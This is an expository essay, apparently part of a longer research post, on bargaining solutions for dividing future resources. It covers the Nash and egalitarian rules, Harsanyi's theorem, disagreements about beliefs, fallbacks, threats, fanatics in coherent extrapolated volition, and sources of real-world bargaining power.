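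Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that replacing contraction independence with individual monotonicity gives another set of four axioms that leads to a unique rule. Suppose that, in the original example, a new technology lets A have her maximum of 1 while B still gets 0.55. They can also agree to a lottery between this and B having everything. For any utility A gets above zero, B could now have more than before. Yet the Nash solution moves to the new option, and B's utility falls from 0.577 to 0.55. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, both utilities rise from 0.618 to 0.69.

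But that rule gives people more when the most they could get is higher. If A's limit of two thirds disappears, her share rises from 0.481 to 0.618 and B's utility falls from 0.721 to 0.618, although every agreement that was open to him before is still available. Under the egalitarian rule, A's share is 0.618 with or without the limit. Samet and Kalai (1985) extended the egalitarian rule to games in which smaller groups can also cooperate, in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, and found that, given some other weak axioms, egalitarian rules are the only monotonic ones.

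Strict equality can waste resources, however. If A could use only half the resources, the egalitarian rule would give A and B a utility of 0.5 each. B needs a quarter of the resources for that, so another quarter would go unused. An obvious fix is to raise the smallest gain as far as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can have a similar problem with more than two parties. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) modifies it in this way for any number of parties.

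### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

The utilitarian sum is not really a bargaining rule, since the fallback matters only if somebody would refuse the result. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for it in 1955. He imagined a planner who chooses for society and proved that the planner must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ, if two conditions hold:

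- Every person, and the planner too, has consistent preferences over gambles, so that expected utility describes them.
- Whenever every person is indifferent between two options, so is the planner.

If A and B toss a coin for all the resources, each has an expected utility of ½. Each also has a utility of ½ if A gets half the resources for certain, B gets a quarter and the rest goes unused. Both are indifferent between the coin toss and this division, so the planner must be too. The planner's value for the point (½, ½) is therefore halfway between the values for (1, 0) and (0, 1). The same reasoning applies to every other lottery, and only a weighted sum fits all of them. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, but other writers have since published sound ones.

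The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. If B's utilities are doubled and B's weight is halved, the planner makes the same choices, so "equal weights" has no meaning without a common unit. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about a later version of the theorem, which guarantees nonnegative weights but not equal ones. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) attributes the theorem's silence on weights to the many valid choices of common unit, each of which leads to its own weights. In a case where comparable utilities no longer have the form Harsanyi assumed, its method leads to the Nash product instead.

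Some researchers have tried to determine the weights. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* adds a further condition that makes them equal, and *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) derives unique weights from people's preferences alone. But unique weights aren't necessarily fair. Giving everybody a scale from 0 to 1 also settles the weights, and in the example it gives A three quarters of the resources just because her enjoyment doesn't level off.

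Each of the original divisions in the example maximises some weighted sum. The sum gives the Nash division if B's weight is about 1.15 times A's, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky division if it is about 1.24 times A's. So someone who favours equal weights in a sum wants a different division from someone who favours equal weights in a product.

Harsanyi's theorem also started a long debate about its ethical meaning, which *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarises. Part of the debate concerns equity. A planner who gives A and B equal weight is indifferent between tossing a coin for the whole prize and handing it to A. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer because it gives B a chance.

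### When numbers of people matter

Under the Nash rule, large groups get large shares even though nobody gives them any special weight. Suppose group g has n_g members out of N people, and gets a share s_g of the resources to use as its members think best. Every member values this share at s_g and would get nothing without an agreement. Since each person is a party, the product contains the factor s_g once for every member, so the Nash solution maximises

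∏ s_g^(n_g), where the shares add up to 1.

It is easier to maximise the logarithm, Σ n_g ln s_g. A little more for group g raises this total at the rate n_g/s_g, while taking it from group h lowers the total at the rate n_h/s_h. At the maximum, the rates are equal for all groups. As the shares add up to 1, the common rate must be N, and so

s_g = n_g/N.

Each group's share of the resources equals its share of the people. If 900 ecologists and 100 welfarists divided the galaxies this way, the ecologists would get 90 percent and the welfarists 10 percent, even if the welfarists claimed to care a thousand times as much.

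Other rules also count every person equally but give different results. If everyone's gains are measured on the same scale, the total is largest when the ecologists get all the galaxies, because each galaxy pleases 900 people instead of 100. The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules require every individual to gain equally, and because all the members of a group benefit from the same resources, the two groups get half each. Under these rules, a single person with an unusual ideal could claim half the universe against everybody else. If each person wanted a private plot, the egalitarian rule would give everyone a plot of the same size, and the larger group would again have 90 percent.

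The headcount result also depends on people valuing resources linearly. If the members of one group value its share at the square root, as B does, each of them adds only half as much to the exponent. Two people with B's tastes, sharing one portion, would then be needed to get as much as A. The result also changes if the fallback isn't zero. And it makes the division depend heavily on who counts as a separate party, which becomes a serious problem with billions of animals or minds that can copy themselves.

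### What people choose as a compromise

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people prefer the sum or the product. Participants imagined that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. The proposals might cut waiting times, travel times or the cost of a visit, or add years to people's lives. Participants then chose the "best compromise".

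In one example, a proposal saves one group $1 per visit and the other two $101 each, while another saves every group $51. The unequal proposal has the higher total savings ($203 against $153), but the equal one has the higher product (132,651 against 10,201).

For the main set of scenarios, the researchers used only the values 1, 51 and 101. The proposal with the highest sum differed from the one with the highest product in just 162 of the 19,657 possible scenarios, and they drew 18 of these at random. Some participants saw a bar chart in which the proposal with the highest sum covered the largest area, some saw a three-dimensional chart in which the proposal with the highest product filled the largest volume, and others saw both charts or neither.

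Each version produced 216 responses to the scenarios where the rules disagreed. With the area chart, 165 responses were for the proposal favoured by the product rule and 26 were for the one favoured by the sum rule. With no chart, the figures were 116 and 37. The remaining responses were for a proposal that neither rule favoured. Random guessing would have given each proposal about 72 responses, so people chose the sum rule's proposal less often than chance, even when the chart was designed to make it look large.

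The result without charts is less reliable. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 56 of 132 responses picked it without a chart, compared with 97 of 132 with the area chart. Many participants apparently found the bare numbers hard to use.

People may prefer the product's choices without multiplying anything, simply because they dislike leaving one group with almost nothing. Moore and colleagues doubt that people multiply, so they also tested a sum with a penalty for inequality. Whenever the two rules gave different choices, participants preferred the product's. At two moderate penalty settings the choices were always the same, so the experiment couldn't separate the rules. Participants also preferred the product to a rule that maximises the smallest gain.

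All the participants were adults in the United States, and only 646 of the 3,239 people who took the qualifying test passed it. The groups were always the same size, so the experiment didn't test the headcount result. The wording may also have mattered, since the "best compromise" need not be the best or fairest outcome. Still, the results count against treating the sum as the obvious default. The choice of rule could also matter often in practice, though how often varies a lot. The sum and the product disagreed in 15 percent of cases in a large collection of moral dilemmas, but in only 0.7 percent of cases from a well-known survey about whom self-driving cars should save.

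### When the parties disagree about the facts

Another limit of Harsanyi's theorem is that it assumes everyone uses the same probabilities, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out. People bargaining over the far future would probably disagree about what will happen as well as about what is good.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies two parties who build a machine to act for both of them. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the cake will look red to the robot and a 10 percent chance that it will look green. Bob's probabilities are the reverse.

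If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If they instead tell it to give Alice everything when the cake looks red and Bob everything when it looks green, each is 90% sure of getting the whole cake and expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan. Critch proved that the robot can't follow the plan by maximising a sum with fixed weights. It would always split the cake unless the weights were very unequal, and in that case at least one of them would still expect less than 27.

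His general result is that a policy is Pareto optimal only if it multiplies each party's weight by the probability the party assigned to what the machine has observed. With equal starting weights, a red cake changes them to 0.5 × 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 for Bob, a ratio of 9 to 1. The machine also uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action would serve that party. The Nash solution leads to the same kind of shift because it is also Pareto optimal. With a fallback of zero, it would select the same plan for the cake.

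The effect on A and B would be large. Suppose they start with equal weights in the sum, and A gives some event a probability of 0.9 while B gives it 0.1. If it happens, B's share falls from a quarter to 0.3 percent. If it doesn't, A gets nothing. Both would still welcome the arrangement in advance, because each expects to gain. A's expected utility rises from 0.75 to about 0.90, and B's from 0.5 to about 0.91. The shifts compound, so after three independent events with the same forecasts, all of which A got right, A's weight would be 729 times B's.

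This is arguably fair, because both parties accept the bet and expect to gain, and keeping the weights fixed would deny them a deal they want. Critch stresses that he didn't assume good forecasters deserve more. The shift in weights follows from Pareto optimality.

But Alice and Bob can't both be right to expect 27. Whatever the cake's colour, one of them gets 30 and the other gets nothing, when they could have had 20 each. An onlooker who added their utilities together would see a certain loss of 10, whatever colour they expected. The event may also be irrelevant to the dispute, as it is here, since neither of them cares what colour the cake is. A good forecast also doesn't show that someone's aims are better or that their suffering matters more. Critch mentions that the shift might feel to a person like discovering the right answer to a moral question, but he calls the link between facts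 and values that would justify this a fiction.

Losing such a bet seems fair when two governments have knowingly made it. But in a hypothetical bargain nobody has made a bet, and it would be strange to tell people that they lost most of their influence over the future because of one they would have accepted. So giving everyone equal weight at the start does not reliably give them an equal say later.

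The problem would be smaller if the parties shared what they knew. Critch assumes each party knows what the other believes and keeps its own beliefs anyway. He accepts that this is unrealistic when one has seen evidence the other hasn't, and suggests they might trade information for weight. Coherent extrapolated volition might remove many factual disagreements before the bargain began. If the parties' beliefs became identical, the weights would stay fixed and Harsanyi's formula would apply again.

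Critch's theorem doesn't specify the starting weights, and serving only one party can also be Pareto optimal. He adds that parties might lie about their beliefs or exaggerate how well they would do without a deal. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) think that contracts with explicit bets could make negotiations more successful, as long as the parties still honour them once the bets are settled. A party outweighed 729 to 1 would have little reason to honour the contract if walking away offered anything better.

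## What happens if there is no agreement

What a party could get by walking away affects the agreement even if nobody walks away. When A and B divided some resources, neither got anything without a deal, and the Nash solution gave A 2/3. Suppose A could now get a utility of 0.5 without B's help, while B would still get nothing. The Nash solution then maximises (x − 0.5)√(1 − x), where x is A's share. At the maximum, 1/(x − 0.5) = 1/(2(1 − x)), so x = 5/6. A's share rises from 2/3 to 5/6, and B's halves.

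A and B still have equal weights, but with a fallback of zero, A would have needed 2.5 times B's weight to do as well. If B had the fallback of 0.5 instead, A's share would drop to 0.411. So equal weights don't give people equal influence when their fallbacks differ.

Choosing another rule doesn't remove the problem. With A's fallback at 0.5, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives her 0.809 and the egalitarian rule gives her 0.866. Maximising the sum of utilities still gives her 0.75, but only because that exceeds her fallback. If she could get 0.8 without an agreement, she would refuse anything less.

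Moore and colleagues consider the fallback a minor assumption. They argue that someone who can say how good each proposal would be for each party can usually also say how good doing nothing would be. That seems reasonable for the health department in their experiment, which could presumably carry on as before. The argument is less helpful for the far future, where people disagree about what "doing nothing" would mean.

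### Five possible fallbacks

The table gives the Nash solution for A and B under five fallbacks. For the status quo, it assumes that A already controls half the resources and nobody uses the rest. For the worst possible outcome, it assumes that A could end up with a utility of −4 and B with −1.

| Fallback | Utilities of A and B | A's share | Whom it favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status quo | 0.5 and 0 | 0.833 | people who are content with things as they are |
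| Each party keeps its own share | 0.5 and 0.707 | 0.5 | parties who can do well alone |
| Random dictator | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.631 | parties who don't mind risk, or who would treat the losers badly |
| No future at all | 0 and 0 | 0.667 | parties who mind extinction least |
| Worst possible outcome | −4 and −1 | 0 | parties with the least to fear |

People who like the status quo have little reason to give anything up, as with the ecologists when the fallback left wild ecosystems alone.

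If the fallback is for each party to keep its own share, A and B can't improve on an even split, because anything one gained the other would lose. Some researchers had a similar problem when they used a model of a moral parliament to divide a budget among several worldviews. At first, each worldview could spend its own slice of the budget if it didn't like the compromise. Most had a project that suited them very well, so they all preferred the fallback to any deal. With a neutral fallback of zero, the model found compromises, but many worldviews would rather have kept their slices.

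*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) builds this kind of fallback into a method for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets a share of the person's resources in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true, and the method then allows trades between the theories. One critic objected that a method for handling moral uncertainty ought to explain why resources should be divided this way instead of assuming it. The same objection applies to a bargain over the far future that starts from equal shares.

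Under a random-dictator baseline, A and B each have a 50% chance of controlling everything if they don't agree. B is risk-averse and would much rather have half for certain, so the lottery weakens his bargaining position, and A negotiates a share of 0.631 instead of 0.5.

The two-round bargain described earlier used extinction as its fallback. Antinatalists, who think it is wrong to bring new people into existence, might prefer an empty universe to almost any future the others would accept, so it would be hard to offer them anything better.

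With the worst possible outcome as the fallback, A gets nothing because that outcome is four times as bad for her as for B. (If it were equally terrible for both, her share would approach 0.75, the division that maximises the sum.) A researcher who worked on the moral parliament gave a similar example in a discussion of John's Deep Democracy. One worldview is concerned with suffering everywhere and the other only with what happens locally, and their supporters have to choose between two plans.

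| Plan | Gains over the status quo | Product | Gains over the worst outcome | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2 and 10 | 20 | 10,002 and 12 | 120,024 |
| Second | 4 and 6 | 24 | 10,004 and 8 | 80,032 |

When gains are measured from the status quo, the second plan gives the worldview that cares about everyone twice the gain of the first, so the Nash solution selects the second plan. When gains are measured from the worst outcome, the second plan raises that worldview's gain by only 0.02 percent, and the local worldview gets the first plan, which it prefers. The worldview that cares about everyone loses most of its influence because it cares about a catastrophe that the local worldview would hardly mind.

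### When the bargainers are moral theories

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), like Plant, consider one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The theories are the parties, and the person's confidence in each theory is its bargaining weight. The theories don't literally negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if their talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the person has to choose a fallback that leads to sensible recommendations.

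If the theories reach no agreement, the outcome could be doing nothing, doing whatever is best for non-moral reasons, or holding a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the person's confidence in it. Another possibility is the anti-utopia point, which gives each theory the lowest value it assigns to any available option, even if no single option is the worst according to all of them.

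If the anti-utopia point is used, an option with no chance of being chosen can still affect the result. In one example, Abdullah has to choose among four grant applications and is torn between two kinds of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

| Application | Value if all animals count | Value if only humans count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
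| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Getting rid of a disease that affects humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah gives both theories equal weight. Without the rat experiments, the lowest values are 10 and 0. The disease project gives a product of 5 × 9 = 45 and the cash gives 0 × 10 = 0, so he chooses the disease project. With them, the lowest values are −50 and 0. The disease project gives 65 × 9 = 585 and the cash gives 60 × 10 = 600, so he chooses the cash. The rat experiments change his decision even though he was never going to accept that application. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to take the lowest values only from the Pareto optimal options, which would exclude the rat experiments.

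The outcome of bargaining also depends on how many decisions it covers. In another of their examples, Jenny can either kill one person or let two die. She can also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to a utilitarian theory, which puts most weight on preventing extinction, and a common-sense theory, which puts most weight on not killing. If she treats the two decisions separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each, which has an expected value of 0 on both theories. If she treats them together, she can let the two people die and spend the money on extinction risk, which has a value of 9 on both theories. This suggests that people bargaining over the far future should try to settle everything together, though that would be much harder.

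Some fallbacks let a very unlikely theory determine the decision. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure of one theory, gives another 1 percent, and has to choose between the top option on each theory. Suppose also that, on the unlikely theory, the fallback is no worse than the likely theory's top option. The Nash solution then selects the unlikely theory's top option if, on the likely theory, getting the fallback instead of its own top option would be more than 100 times as bad as getting the unlikely theory's. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether this happens in real cases, partly because it depends on how one chooses the fallback.

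### People who want others to suffer

The same imbalance can arise between people if some of them want to hurt the rest. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) looks at the version of coherent extrapolated volition that uses Bostrom's parliament. The delegates have to bargain as if a lottery would decide the vote, although it never does. Cederborg assumes the AI represents everyone's wishes perfectly, so the problem isn't a technical failure.

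Cederborg imagines a tiny group of fanatics who think everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment the AI can devise. They would give up their small chance of imposing this in exchange for a large chance of a lesser punishment. The heretics' delegates would agree, because even a small chance of the worst punishment is more frightening than the lesser one. But the lesser punishment could still be horrific, since a very intelligent AI could probably think of something far worse. In his example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic to care about and then tortures those minds.

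Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note that he added to the Arbital page in 2023. He supposes that 1 percent of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If a lottery chose the dictator, the other 99 percent could expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

If there is no agreement and the 1 percent create hell, everyone else would be slightly worse off than if they had nothing at all. They might therefore agree to let the 1 percent use all the resources in return for not creating hell.

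This calculation shows what the majority would accept, but what they would get depends on the bargaining rule. Suppose the 1 percent value having all the resources half as much as creating hell, and everyone else values resources linearly. If each person has equal weight, the Nash solution would give the 1 percent only about 3 percent of the resources. It would give them everything if hell were roughly 10,000 times as bad as heaven is good. That threshold isn't very reassuring, because Cederborg sees no limit to how bad a superintelligence could make hell.

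The same problem arises with less extreme numbers. A reviewer of Cederborg's post suggested an example in which five people choose between cake and spanking, and one of them is a sadist. Suppose the other four value cake at 1 and a severe spanking at −10. With a random dictator, each of the four can expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. They would therefore agree to a mild spanking that they value at −1, although four of the five people want cake.

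A defender of coherent extrapolated volition could reply that such wishes would disappear once people knew more, as Fred's wish to kill Steve did. Some of them probably would, but the random-dictator baseline can give a lot of power to even a few people who keep such wishes.

If the fallback were a world without superintelligence, fanatics would lose their chance of becoming dictator, but agreement might become impossible. Cederborg imagines two people, Gregg and Jeff, who are both committed to punishing heretics but disagree about who the heretics are. Everyone is a heretic according to at least one of them, so any improvement in anyone's life is bad according to Gregg or Jeff. If neither will accept an AI that spares heretics, whatever he gets in return, no Pareto improvement can help anyone, and two such people among billions would be enough to block every agreement.

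A fanatic who is willing to compromise could be more dangerous than one who isn't. Suppose the only parties are a man who wants half of humanity to suffer and an altruist who cares about how well people live on average. They could agree to make life wonderful for one half of humanity and terrible for the other, which both would prefer to the world as it was.

### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

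Cederborg's fanatics would punish heretics even if nobody offered them anything to stop. Someone who makes a strategic threat, by contrast, would rather not carry it out and makes it only to get a better deal. A bargaining rule might discourage strategic threats by refusing to reward them, but sincere fanatics would still want to punish heretics.

In 1953, Nash extended his model so that the parties could choose what they would do if the talks failed. A party can then improve its position by choosing something that hurts the other side. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows that a bargain based on such threats can be worse than a Nash equilibrium, where each party does what is best for itself given what the others do. He studies agents in distant parts of the universe who can't communicate and so can't make explicit threats. He thinks threats might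 still matter, for the same reasons that bargaining theory is relevant to such agents at all. In a hypothetical bargain, the theorist likewise has to decide whether the imagined parties may threaten each other.

The coco value, short for cooperative–competitive value, heavily rewards threats. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai proposed it in 2013 for two players who can pay each other. It divides their game into a cooperative part, in which both try to get the largest total payoff, and a competitive part, in which each tries to beat the other by as much as possible. Each player gets half the largest total, and the loser of the competitive part then pays the winner half the winning margin.

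Suppose Nora has a button that would cost Sam $1,000 and wouldn't affect her. Their combined payoff is highest, at $0, when she leaves the button alone. In the competitive part she would press it and end up $1,000 ahead of him, so under the coco value Sam pays her $500 not to. Diffractor (2022) points out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that this would encourage everyone to invent nastier ways of hurting each other, even if nobody ever used them.

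Kalai and Kalai proved that only the coco value satisfies a certain list of axioms, so anyone who wants a different result has to drop one of them. Diffractor drops the axiom that having more options never makes a player worse off. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If one car was built without a steering wheel, a sensible opponent will swerve. If that car can be steered, the opponent can demand that its driver swerve some of the time. In the same way, Sam might pay Nora if some accident had made it impossible for her to do anything except press the button, but it doesn't follow that he should pay her when she could leave it alone.

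Diffractor suggests basing the fallback on what the players would do if the talks failed. Each would choose what was best for themselves given the other's choice, perhaps using a shared random signal, as drivers use a traffic light. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. The players would then split the gains from cooperating equally.

Diffractor later proposed another solution, the ROSE value. In the simplest case, one player can act and the other can only pay. The player who acts chooses the action with the largest total payoff, and in return gets what their own favourite action is worth to them, plus perhaps a cent. If both can act, the solution averages the results of each player moving first. Neither can gain just by destroying some of the other's payoff, because this reduces the total by the same amount.

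The table gives the amount Sam would pay Nora under each approach, ignoring the extra cent. The button would always cost him $1,000.

| What pressing the button is worth to Nora | Coco value | Correlated equilibrium as fallback | ROSE value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −$10 | $495 | $0 | $0 |
| $0 | $500 | $0 to $500 | $0 |
| $10 | $505 | $505 | $10 |

If pressing the button would cost Nora $10, she wouldn't press it when the talks failed. Her threat is purely strategic, so both of Diffractor's solutions give her nothing. If she would enjoy pressing it, the correlated equilibrium doesn't help Sam, because she would carry out the threat. The ROSE value limits what Sam pays her to what the pleasure is worth to her, however much the button would hurt him.

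When Nora doesn't care either way, pressing the button and leaving it alone are both equilibria, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose between them. It is also unclear how to extend this approach to more than two players, because what a group can achieve depends on what everyone outside it does. Treutlein found a related problem with using a Nash equilibrium as the fallback. Two parties can sometimes benefit by cooperating in a way that hurts a third, and in some cases no agreement is both stable and better than the fallback for everyone. He suggests a different fallback that would guarantee a stable agreement under certain assumptions.

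One commenter on Diffractor's post doubted that a player should ignore extreme threats. A driver who is free to choose any policy could decide in advance to go straight if the talks failed, because this would lead to a better deal. The commenter also suggested that the fallback should match what actually happens when people fail to agree, which is hard to find out because nobody observes the conflicts that people avoid.

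The ROSE value has limits too. Diffractor has a proof that it is the only reasonable solution in the simplest case, but no fully satisfactory proof for two players who can both act. A player may still gain from conditional threats, which depend on what the other player does and can be hard to tell apart from conditional rewards. The result also depends on when the players bargain. A baker who would otherwise throw away a loaf gets a cent for it, even if the ingredients cost $1. If he phones the customer before baking it, he can ask for $1.01.

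With two players, each does at least as well under the ROSE value as under a random dictator. That seems fair if they both want something harmless. But if one sincerely wants the other to suffer, the potential victim still has to make concessions to get the fanatic to give up the chance to be dictator. Those concessions could be very large if the fanatic cares about little else.

### Testing the remedies

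Cederborg proposes giving each person a say over other people's preferences about them. For example, the AI would count a preference about Steve only if it expressed concern for his wellbeing or he approved of counting it. The heretics would no longer have to bargain with the fanatics, because the AI would ignore the fanatics' wish to punish them. Gregg and Jeff couldn't block every agreement either, because their objections to other people living well wouldn't count.

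The first round of the two-round bargain does something similar, but it sets aside friendly wishes about other people as well as hostile ones. Cederborg's rule keeps the friendly ones, so the AI has to tell the two apart. Someone who believes torture will save Steve's soul could claim to be concerned for his wellbeing. It is also unclear which preferences are about Steve. Cederborg notes that someone could hurt him without touching him, by creating minds he would care about and hurting them. The rule may not cover these minds, and Steve might never find out about them.

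Cederborg admits that many borderline cases would be arbitrary, and he presents the rule as necessary for safety but not sufficient. He argues that any AI that does what a group wants would be extremely dangerous for individuals, because billions of other people would decide which preferences about each individual it adopted. The example of the fanatics doesn't support so broad a claim. Cederborg accepts that the example fails if the delegates don't have to bargain as if a lottery would decide the vote. He replies that a narrow majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else, but whether it could depends on what replaces the lottery.

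Another remedy is to exclude some people from the bargain. When the moral parliament researcher asked how to choose a fallback, a supporter of Nash bargaining expected to have to give up either some of the parties or some desirable property of the bargain. People left out would have no reason to cooperate. They could also end up like the suffering half of humanity in the altruist's deal, whose welfare counted only through the altruist. It seems safer to remove hostile preferences and keep the people who hold them as parties. But someone would have to decide which preferences were hostile, and a majority might use that power against an unpopular religion.

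A better baseline could make these filters less important. Suppose that, if the talks failed, each person would get an equal share of the resources and protection from everyone else. The fanatics could not punish other people, so they could not demand anything in return for holding back. Gregg and Jeff might still reject every proposal, but everyone would have a reasonably good life even without an agreement. The fanatics could still use their own shares to create minds and torture them, unless the protection covered those minds too.

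This baseline takes several moral questions out of the negotiation. Before bargaining starts, someone has to decide that people are entitled to equal shares, that nobody may use their share to hurt others, and who counts as one of those others. The parties can't settle these questions by bargaining, because until they have the answers they don't know what each of them would get by refusing a deal.

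## Why real negotiations favour the influential

Equal shares and protection from attack would be a fair starting point for a bargain, but real negotiators start with whatever they already have. A government with a strong army keeps it during the talks, and a company that makes a vital component can still refuse to sell it. These advantages shape the agreement even if nobody mentions them.

### Where bargaining power comes from

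Suppose a rich government and a poor one have to divide the rights to settle 100 star systems, and each cares only about how many it gets. If neither could settle any without a deal and they had equal bargaining weights, each would get 50. The table lists five advantages that could give the rich government more than 50.

| Advantage | Example | What it changes in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A better fallback | it could settle 60 systems without a deal | its own fallback |
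| Patience | delay costs it less | the bargaining weights |
| Control of the agenda | it writes every proposal, and the poor government can only accept or refuse | the bargaining weights, or the feasible set if it keeps some options off the table |
| Being needed | nobody else can build the probes | the poor government's fallback |
| A seat at the table | the two governments divide systems that a third had hoped to settle | the list of parties |

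If the rich government had a fallback of 60 systems, it would get 80 under the Nash solution, because the two sides would split the remaining 40 equally. If only the rich government could make proposals, it could take nearly everything above the poor government's fallback.

Supplying something essential gives bargaining power only if the buyer can't easily get it elsewhere. Mohseni (2026) proves a version of this in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, for groups of people who supply an AI with something it depends on. If several identical groups can supply it, they undercut one another until each gets only its fallback, however much the AI depends on them.

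People who aren't represented in a negotiation may lose even when every party to it gains. Fifty countries negotiated the United Nations Charter in San Francisco in 1945. Only four were African, because European empires ruled most of the continent. The Charter would affect the people there too. Giving every government a seat wouldn't treat people equally either. If a country of 1 million people and a country of 1 billion bargain with equal weights, each citizen of the smaller country counts 1,000 times as much as each citizen of the larger one. A government may also pursue aims that most of its citizens don't share.

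### Patience and the first offer

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of patience in bargaining in 1982. Suppose the two governments take turns proposing a division, one proposal a year, until one accepts. Each year of delay makes a deal worth 1 percent less to the rich government and 5 percent less to the poor one, which urgently needs money. Their discount factors are therefore d₁ = 0.99 and d₂ = 0.95.

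A government making a proposal has to offer the other just enough that waiting a year to make its own proposal isn't worthwhile. Let x be the rich government's share when it makes the proposal, and y its share when the poor government does. Then

1 − x = d₂(1 − y) and y = d₁x.

Putting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂) = 0.05/0.0595 ≈ 0.84.

The rich government gets 84 systems if it goes first and 83 if it goes second. In both cases the other side accepts the first proposal, so nobody waits. The poor government does badly because both sides know how much it would lose by waiting.

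Going first matters more when everyone loses more from delay. The first government to propose would get 51 systems if both lost 5 percent of the value each year, and 67 if both lost half.

The poor government might vow to reject anything below 50, but the threat isn't believable. If the rich government offered 40, refusing would mean waiting a year for a deal worth about 16, so the poor government would accept. Rubinstein's solution excludes threats that a party would not want to carry out when the time came. A party that could bind itself to refuse would be in a much stronger position. The model also assumes that each side knows how patient the other is. Real negotiators have to guess, and talks can drag on when they guess wrong.

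Forethought treats differences in patience as a reason to trade, since people who want resources soon, perhaps to help those alive today, can swap later resources for earlier ones. Both sides can gain, but the patient side is likely to get better terms, because people who need food or medicine now can't easily hold out for a larger share of distant galaxies.

### How the weights record power

The asymmetric Nash solution can represent all these advantages. It drops the symmetry axiom from Nash's rule, so the parties' bargaining weights can differ. If the weights add up to 1 and both parties value resources linearly, as the two governments do, each gets its fallback plus a fraction of the remaining resources equal to its weight.

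Rubinstein's model shows where such weights might come from. Suppose the governments exchange proposals every hour, and a year's delay still reduces the value of a deal by 1 percent for the rich government and 5 percent for the other. Then it hardly matters who goes first, and the rich government gets about 83.6 systems. The asymmetric Nash solution gives the same result if the rich government's weight is 0.836 and both fallbacks are zero. That weight is large because the rich government loses less from delay, and it doesn't reflect how much its citizens matter.

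A division of 80 to 20 could come from weights of 0.8 and 0.2 with fallbacks of 0 for both, or from equal weights with fallbacks of 60 and 0. Someone who saw only the final agreement couldn't tell which advantage had produced it. Reformers who removed one advantage might find that another led to the same division.

### An argument about equal weight

In a 2025 debate beneath the LessWrong post *Moral Alignment*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, defended giving every living human equal weight in coherent extrapolated volition. He said that the choice of whom to include is about whom the builders have to cooperate with, and that caring about others is a separate matter. In his view, equal weight is the Schelling point most likely to prevent a fight over who controls the AI.

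His opponent replied that, if cooperation is the reason, the bargain will probably give far too much weight to powerful people such as heads of state and employees of AI companies. The opponent knew of no bargaining problem solved by weighing everyone in the world equally, and expected a few powerful people, some representing whole nations, to settle on an ad hoc division. The opponent thought equal weight was so unlikely that there was little point in discussing it as a practical solution.

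Habryka said he would support another option if it stood out more. But he thought any reasonable division was so much better than a fight that he didn't want to quibble over details. He also thought each added detail would make agreement harder. People would also need to audit the AI's instructions, which favours simple principles. He found it implausible that an unequal deal could succeed without people panicking and racing to build the AI first. He expected most such attempts to end without any good agreement.

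His argument depends partly on complicated deals failing, but governments have sometimes agreed on complicated and unequal rules. In the International Monetary Fund, a country's votes depend mainly on a quota that reflects the size of its economy. The most important decisions need 85 percent of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5 percent, enough to block them. Members have argued about the quotas for decades, but the fund has survived.

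An unequal rule can also be simple. Two governments could divide the galaxies in half, or build an AI that secures control of the future and then tosses a coin to decide which of them gets it. If one government was stronger, they could use a weighted coin. These deals might be easier to audit than a rule that gives everyone equal weight. Anyone could read an instruction to extrapolate 8 billion people's wishes and weigh them equally, but it would be very hard to check that the AI had done it correctly.

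Habryka also pointed out that direct democracies exist and that "one person one vote" is surprisingly close to how people already govern themselves. Extending it to the whole world seemed to him a fairly small step. But democracies count votes only within their own borders, usually to choose leaders, and leave most property with its current owners. Giving everyone equal weight in dividing the whole future would transfer much more power than any election.

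Another commenter argued that democracy spread because governments needed their citizens' work and ideas. China's government achieved growth without giving the public much power, although American politicians had expected trade to make the country democratic. If machines can replace human labour, governments will have even less reason to share power. Equal votes could still survive, since people also value them for their own sake, but the past would be a weaker guide to whether they will.

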